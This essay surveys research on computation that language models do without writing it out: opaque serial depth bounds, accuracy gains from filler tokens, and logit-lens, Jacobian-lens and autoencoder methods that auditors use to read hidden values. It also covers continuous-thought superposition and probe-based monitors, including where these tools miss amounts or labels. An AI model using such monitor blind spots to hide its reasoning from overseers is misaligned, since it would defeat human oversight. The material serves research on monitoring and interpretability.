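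Noise leaves much less of this usable. Claude's count of the characters in a line takes up six dimensions, and six sixteen-bit numbers have room for 96 bits. But the count is typically off by about five characters. If we treat the error as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and the 150 possible counts as equally likely, the state carries only about

$$\log_2 150 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(2\pi e \cdot 5^2\right) \approx 2.9 \text{ bits}$$

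A vector can carry many quantities at once, which is its advantage over a word. It isn't necessarily better at carrying a single quantity, because writing "42" would give the count exactly, which takes 7.2 bits.

### Opaque serial depth

Difficult problems also require steps that depend on earlier steps. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and the only way back to the first layer is through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this fact to measure how much step-by-step work a model could do without writing it down. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation between points that people can read.

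To define length, they treat a network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

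Here $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The size of $C$ can be at most polynomial in the network's parameter count, which rules out giant lookup tables. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps. A layer of neurons that each read four inputs therefore has a depth of 4: one multiplication, two rounds of addition and one ReLU.

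Nobody can search all possible circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from the networks' designs. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, a 27-billion-parameter model. An automatic calculator gives bounds about 28 percent higher. Its results also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are shallower. One such design had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The design also had only 28 layers and a text limit of 512 tokens, so not all of the difference comes from the mixture of experts.

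For the largest Gemma model, the bound is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Adding 100 dots to a question of 100 tokens doubles $T$, which raises the bound by only 20 steps. Filler tokens therefore let a model do more work in parallel, but hardly any more in sequence.

Passing vectors between steps has a much larger effect. If people can't read the vectors, the depths of all the steps add up, so the bound for 100 steps in a model like the largest Gemma would be about 1.2 million. In a recurrent network, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model can store unreadable vectors in a lasting memory and keep working on them, the depth has no fixed limit.

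These figures describe what a design allows rather than what a trained model does, and they depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every token in an ordinary transformer as readable, including tokens such as dots that explain nothing. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the parts counted as readable.

### Gains from rows of dots

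Early tests found no hidden computation over filler tokens. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only with training designed for it. Ryan Greenblatt later found that recent commercial models benefit from filler tokens without such training. For example, adding 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts.

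Brauer and colleagues studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states outsiders can inspect. Each prompt had a question, then filler, then "Answer:". The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
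| Letters | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because the computation at each token can't use later tokens. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in text, could also write the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 to 46 percent when it wrote 25 counting tokens.

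### Reading activations as vocabulary

To see what the models computed at the dots, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The unembedding normally turns only the last layer's vector into scores for tokens. The logit lens applies it to the vector $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

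Here $U$ is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a list of the words that the vector most resembles.

In the two-fact task, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still there, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

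The equations example in the table goes through the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed such values one after another through its layers at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in its layers just before it wrote that value. The dots therefore seem to give the model more positions for its usual silent computation, rather than a way to do written reasoning privately. This comparison covers only one task and one model.

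Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens finds by transplanting the keys and values stored at the filler positions from one question to another. They used 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same added number but different facts. With 100 dots, the answer to the donor question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs. For the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th.

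The transplant produced the donor's answer outright in only 13 percent of the one-fact pairs and 6 percent of the equation pairs. So although the filler states affect the answer, the model also relies on other positions, including the question. In the two-fact task, transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens often detected the first number had 93 percent of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

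### Finding the values without knowing them

These tests used the correct intermediate values, which an auditor wouldn't have. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a method that needs only the hidden states. It works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all questions, which removes tokens that always score highly.
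3. Add up the scores across positions and layers, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Ask another language model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, what the first model was thinking about.

The table shows how often the right values were among the two best candidates, first using the list alone and then using the better of two judges.

| Task and model | List alone | With judge |
|---|---|---|
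| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letters, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letters, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The judge helped most when the list contained related words. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the list, its success on DeepSeek's two-fact questions fell from 82 to 36 percent. When they replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still found the correct pair 39 percent of the time, presumably by supplying the atomic numbers of elements named in the list. The judge therefore reads some values from the list and infers others. An auditor can use both kinds, but only a value read from the list shows that the number itself was in the state.

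These rates cover only questions the model answered correctly, which were fewer than half in the two-fact task. The researchers also chose tasks whose intermediate values are things with names, such as numbers, elements or cities. They note that their method may fail on states that don't correspond to words, such as a distribution over possibilities.

### Gains that don't prove hidden reasoning

An improvement with filler doesn't by itself show that the model worked on the question during the filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. With counting tokens as filler, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 46 to 57 percent on nested arithmetic and from 72 to 82 percent on multiplying four-digit numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, but the researchers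 couldn't insert the filler themselves and warn that selection effects may have distorted this result. None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on nested arithmetic, although several improved at multiplication.

Filler made of animal names helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Copying the activations for the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, in roughly the first 30 of the model's 94 layers, recovered over 90 percent of the difference. A probe could also read the correct answer better from the activations for the animal names than from those for the Fibonacci numbers.

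But in one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from reading anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, so it can't have held steps towards the answer. It may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention. Transplants like those of Brauer and colleagues are better evidence, because they show that the filler states differ between questions in ways that affect the answer.

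In a second task, Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products it marked "N/A" from 33.5 to 44.5 percent, without making its other multiplications less accurate. The model had to determine whether a product it never wrote down was odd, although the last digits of the two numbers are enough to tell.

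### Why a list of words can miss an amount

The logit lens works well when a hidden step corresponds to a word. "Tungsten" and "74" are in the vocabulary, so a state that stands for either may point in roughly the same direction as the word. But a running total or a strength of evidence may lie along a direction that doesn't match any word. The lens ranks the vocabulary for any vector, so it will still return a list of words, but they may have nothing to do with the amount.

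A weighting over options is a mixed case. Suppose a made-up model has to decide whether a question is about the hall or the library and gives the hall a weight of 0.6:

$$h = 0.6\,u_{\text{hall}} + 0.4\,u_{\text{library}}$$

If the two word vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the lens scores "hall" at $0.6s$ and "library" at $0.4s$, where the scale $s$ depends on the rescaling step and the unembedding. After the softmax, "hall" is $e^{0.2s}$ times as likely as "library". If $s$ is 1, this ratio is 1.2, so the model looks almost undecided. If $s$ is 20, the ratio is about 55, and the model looks nearly certain. The lens shows both options in the right order, but its probabilities aren't the weights the model gives them.

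The clearest evidence that such a tool can miss an amount comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the fact that earlier layers may represent things differently from the last. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

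The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the vector $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ before applying the unembedding, so it lists the words that $h_\ell$ makes the model more likely to output at the same position or later.

The researchers used this lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the line-breaking task. When the model simply continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. Replacing the lens's values for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break either.

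When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46". The lens now showed numbers at 20 positions, and the same change turned the answer into "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the change turned "F" into "S". The pattern held across 11 passages. An auditor with only this lens would have found the count when the model had to report it, but not when the model used it to break lines.

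The format of the count may not be the whole explanation, because the lens can miss labels too. In one example, the model correctly continued a passage that required an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. The researchers explain both results by distinguishing automatic processing from information that the model can report or use flexibly. So a word-based reader can also miss a symbol-like state if the task doesn't require the model to name it.

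The lens can reveal an amount when the model turns it into number words. When the researchers asked Claude to silently count the characters in each line, the lens showed "forty" for a line of 40, along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". One would expect a noisy amount to produce this spread of nearby numbers. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

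The Jacobian lens can describe only a small part of a model's internal state. Typically about 25 words are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations. But this part has a large effect on multi-step reasoning. In 90 questions with an unstated intermediate fact, swapping only the part of that fact's representation that the lens can describe changed the answer as predicted 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for swapping the rest.

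### Guessing the quantity first

An auditor can read an amount that has no word by training a regression probe or fitting a curve through average activations. Both methods require examples with known values, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what to measure. Gurnee and colleagues' early probes for line breaking failed partly because they measured the wrong quantities. A word-based lens doesn't require this decision because its candidates come from the vocabulary.

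Newer tools describe states in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The measure of success is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

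where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ the average one. It reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20 to 40 percent of the variation.

Such a description could read "about 42 characters so far", which would remove the need to guess. But the descriptions often have the right theme and made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the description might include a king whom the text doesn't mention. When the description is of an amount, the number is the detail the auditor needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also find that claims are more likely to be true if they appear at several neighbouring tokens. Looking for such repetition would be less useful for a running total, because its value changes from token to token.

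### Several paths in one thought

Continuous chains of thought are a good test of these tools because, in theory, one vector can hold many options at once. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* what this method can do on a search problem. The model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to identify the destination that is reachable from the starting point.

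They constructed a two-layer transformer whose thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points reachable within $c$ steps, and the vectors $u_v$ for the points are perpendicular and have length one. The first layer gathers the two ends of each link in one place. In the second layer, the thought attends to links that start at a point it already contains, and adds the points where they end. The MLP then removes weak traces of other points and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

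Suppose links lead from the start, $r$, to $a$ and $b$, and from $a$ to $c$. After one step the thought is $(u_r + u_a + u_b)/\sqrt{3}$, and after two it is $(u_r + u_a + u_b + u_c)/2$. An auditor can read the thought by taking its dot product with the vector for each point, which after two steps gives 0.5 for the four points reached and 0 for all others. With 100 points reached, each would give only 0.1, so noise would be a bigger problem. The sum also doesn't record how the search reached $c$.

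The number of steps this model needs depends on the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between any two points. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out words takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

In the proof, each point is either in the set or not, so a thought is a collection of symbols, and a reader with the right vocabulary would find them all. In the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained, thoughts were closer to reachable points than to others, as predicted, but they were closest to points at the edge of the search, especially those on the best route. A list of points would leave out these differences in weight. The model solved nearly all the problems, while a model of the same size that wrote out its steps solved about 75 percent.

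*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why training produces this pattern. In a simplified model, how strongly a thought selects matching links stays bounded during training, so the model retains several options instead of one. However, according to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), continuous thoughts accumulate noise over steps, as the unrounded amounts in the 100-step example did.

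### Whether language models keep several options open

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for such mixtures in three kinds of model. First, they gave QwQ-32B, an ordinary language model, a weighted average of word vectors as its next input, using its own output probabilities as weights. The layers processed these blends almost exactly like single words. The internal states produced by a blend and by its most likely word had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

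The weights left little to blend, since their entropy averaged 0.18, about the same as for 96 percent on one word and 4 percent on another. The researchers therefore also gave Pythia-1B blends with equal weights. Its last layers still settled on a few words, while those of a copy with random parameters didn't. This tendency grew gradually during training, which suggests that a model learns it from having to predict one word at a time.

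They then fine-tuned language models with Coconut on a search task like that of Zhu and colleagues. GPT-2 answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, but it did just as well when the researchers removed its continuous thoughts. In three other models, removing them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The logit lens showed the final answer in GPT-2's thoughts from the beginning, so the model had apparently found a shortcut instead of searching step by step.

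Only models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts used them. Removing the thoughts from a two-layer model cut its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Guessing between the two answers would give 50 percent, so the removal must have disrupted more than the search. The thoughts gave the most weight to the correct next point and some to its alternatives. Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model got 96 percent right, compared with 72 percent for a narrow twelve-layer model. This fits the idea that a mixture needs enough dimensions to keep its parts separate.

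Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define a mixture as a distribution over possible next words and look for it with the logit lens, so they could have missed a weighting stored along other directions. Their removal test doesn't have this weakness, because if deleting the thoughts doesn't change the answers, the thoughts weren't needed for the task, whatever their format.

Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows a language model turning a mixture into a choice. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries:

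$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

In early layers, the state changed smoothly with $\alpha$. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. This was measured directly on the activations, without the lens. An auditor who looked only at later layers would find a label and could miss that the input was near the threshold.

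### When an amount is easier to monitor

Amounts can be easier to monitor than labels once an auditor knows what to look for, because an amount may need only one direction. Suppose a model represents how likely a request is to be harmful as a length along a direction $v$. A monitor can calculate $h \cdot v$ with 4,096 multiplications per token and raise an alarm when the result passes a threshold. The auditor can calibrate the scale with clear and borderline cases. If the model instead has an unrelated label for each kind of harmful request, the monitor will miss any kind that isn't on the auditor's list.

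The Jacobian lens can work this way too. An auditor can follow the strength of a single word's direction from token to token instead of ranking the whole vocabulary, so the monitor measures an amount even though the content is a word.

This advantage depends on the shape of the representation. A straight direction can track the character count quite well, but it can't give the last digit of a number if the model represents that digit on a circle, where 9 is next to 0. As with any probe, the auditor also has to check that the model uses the amount the probe reads.

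An auditor can also use the two kinds of tool together. If a lens lists both "hall" and "library", the auditor knows which options to measure. The auditor can then train a probe on examples in which the evidence for each option varies by known amounts, and use it to find out whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided.
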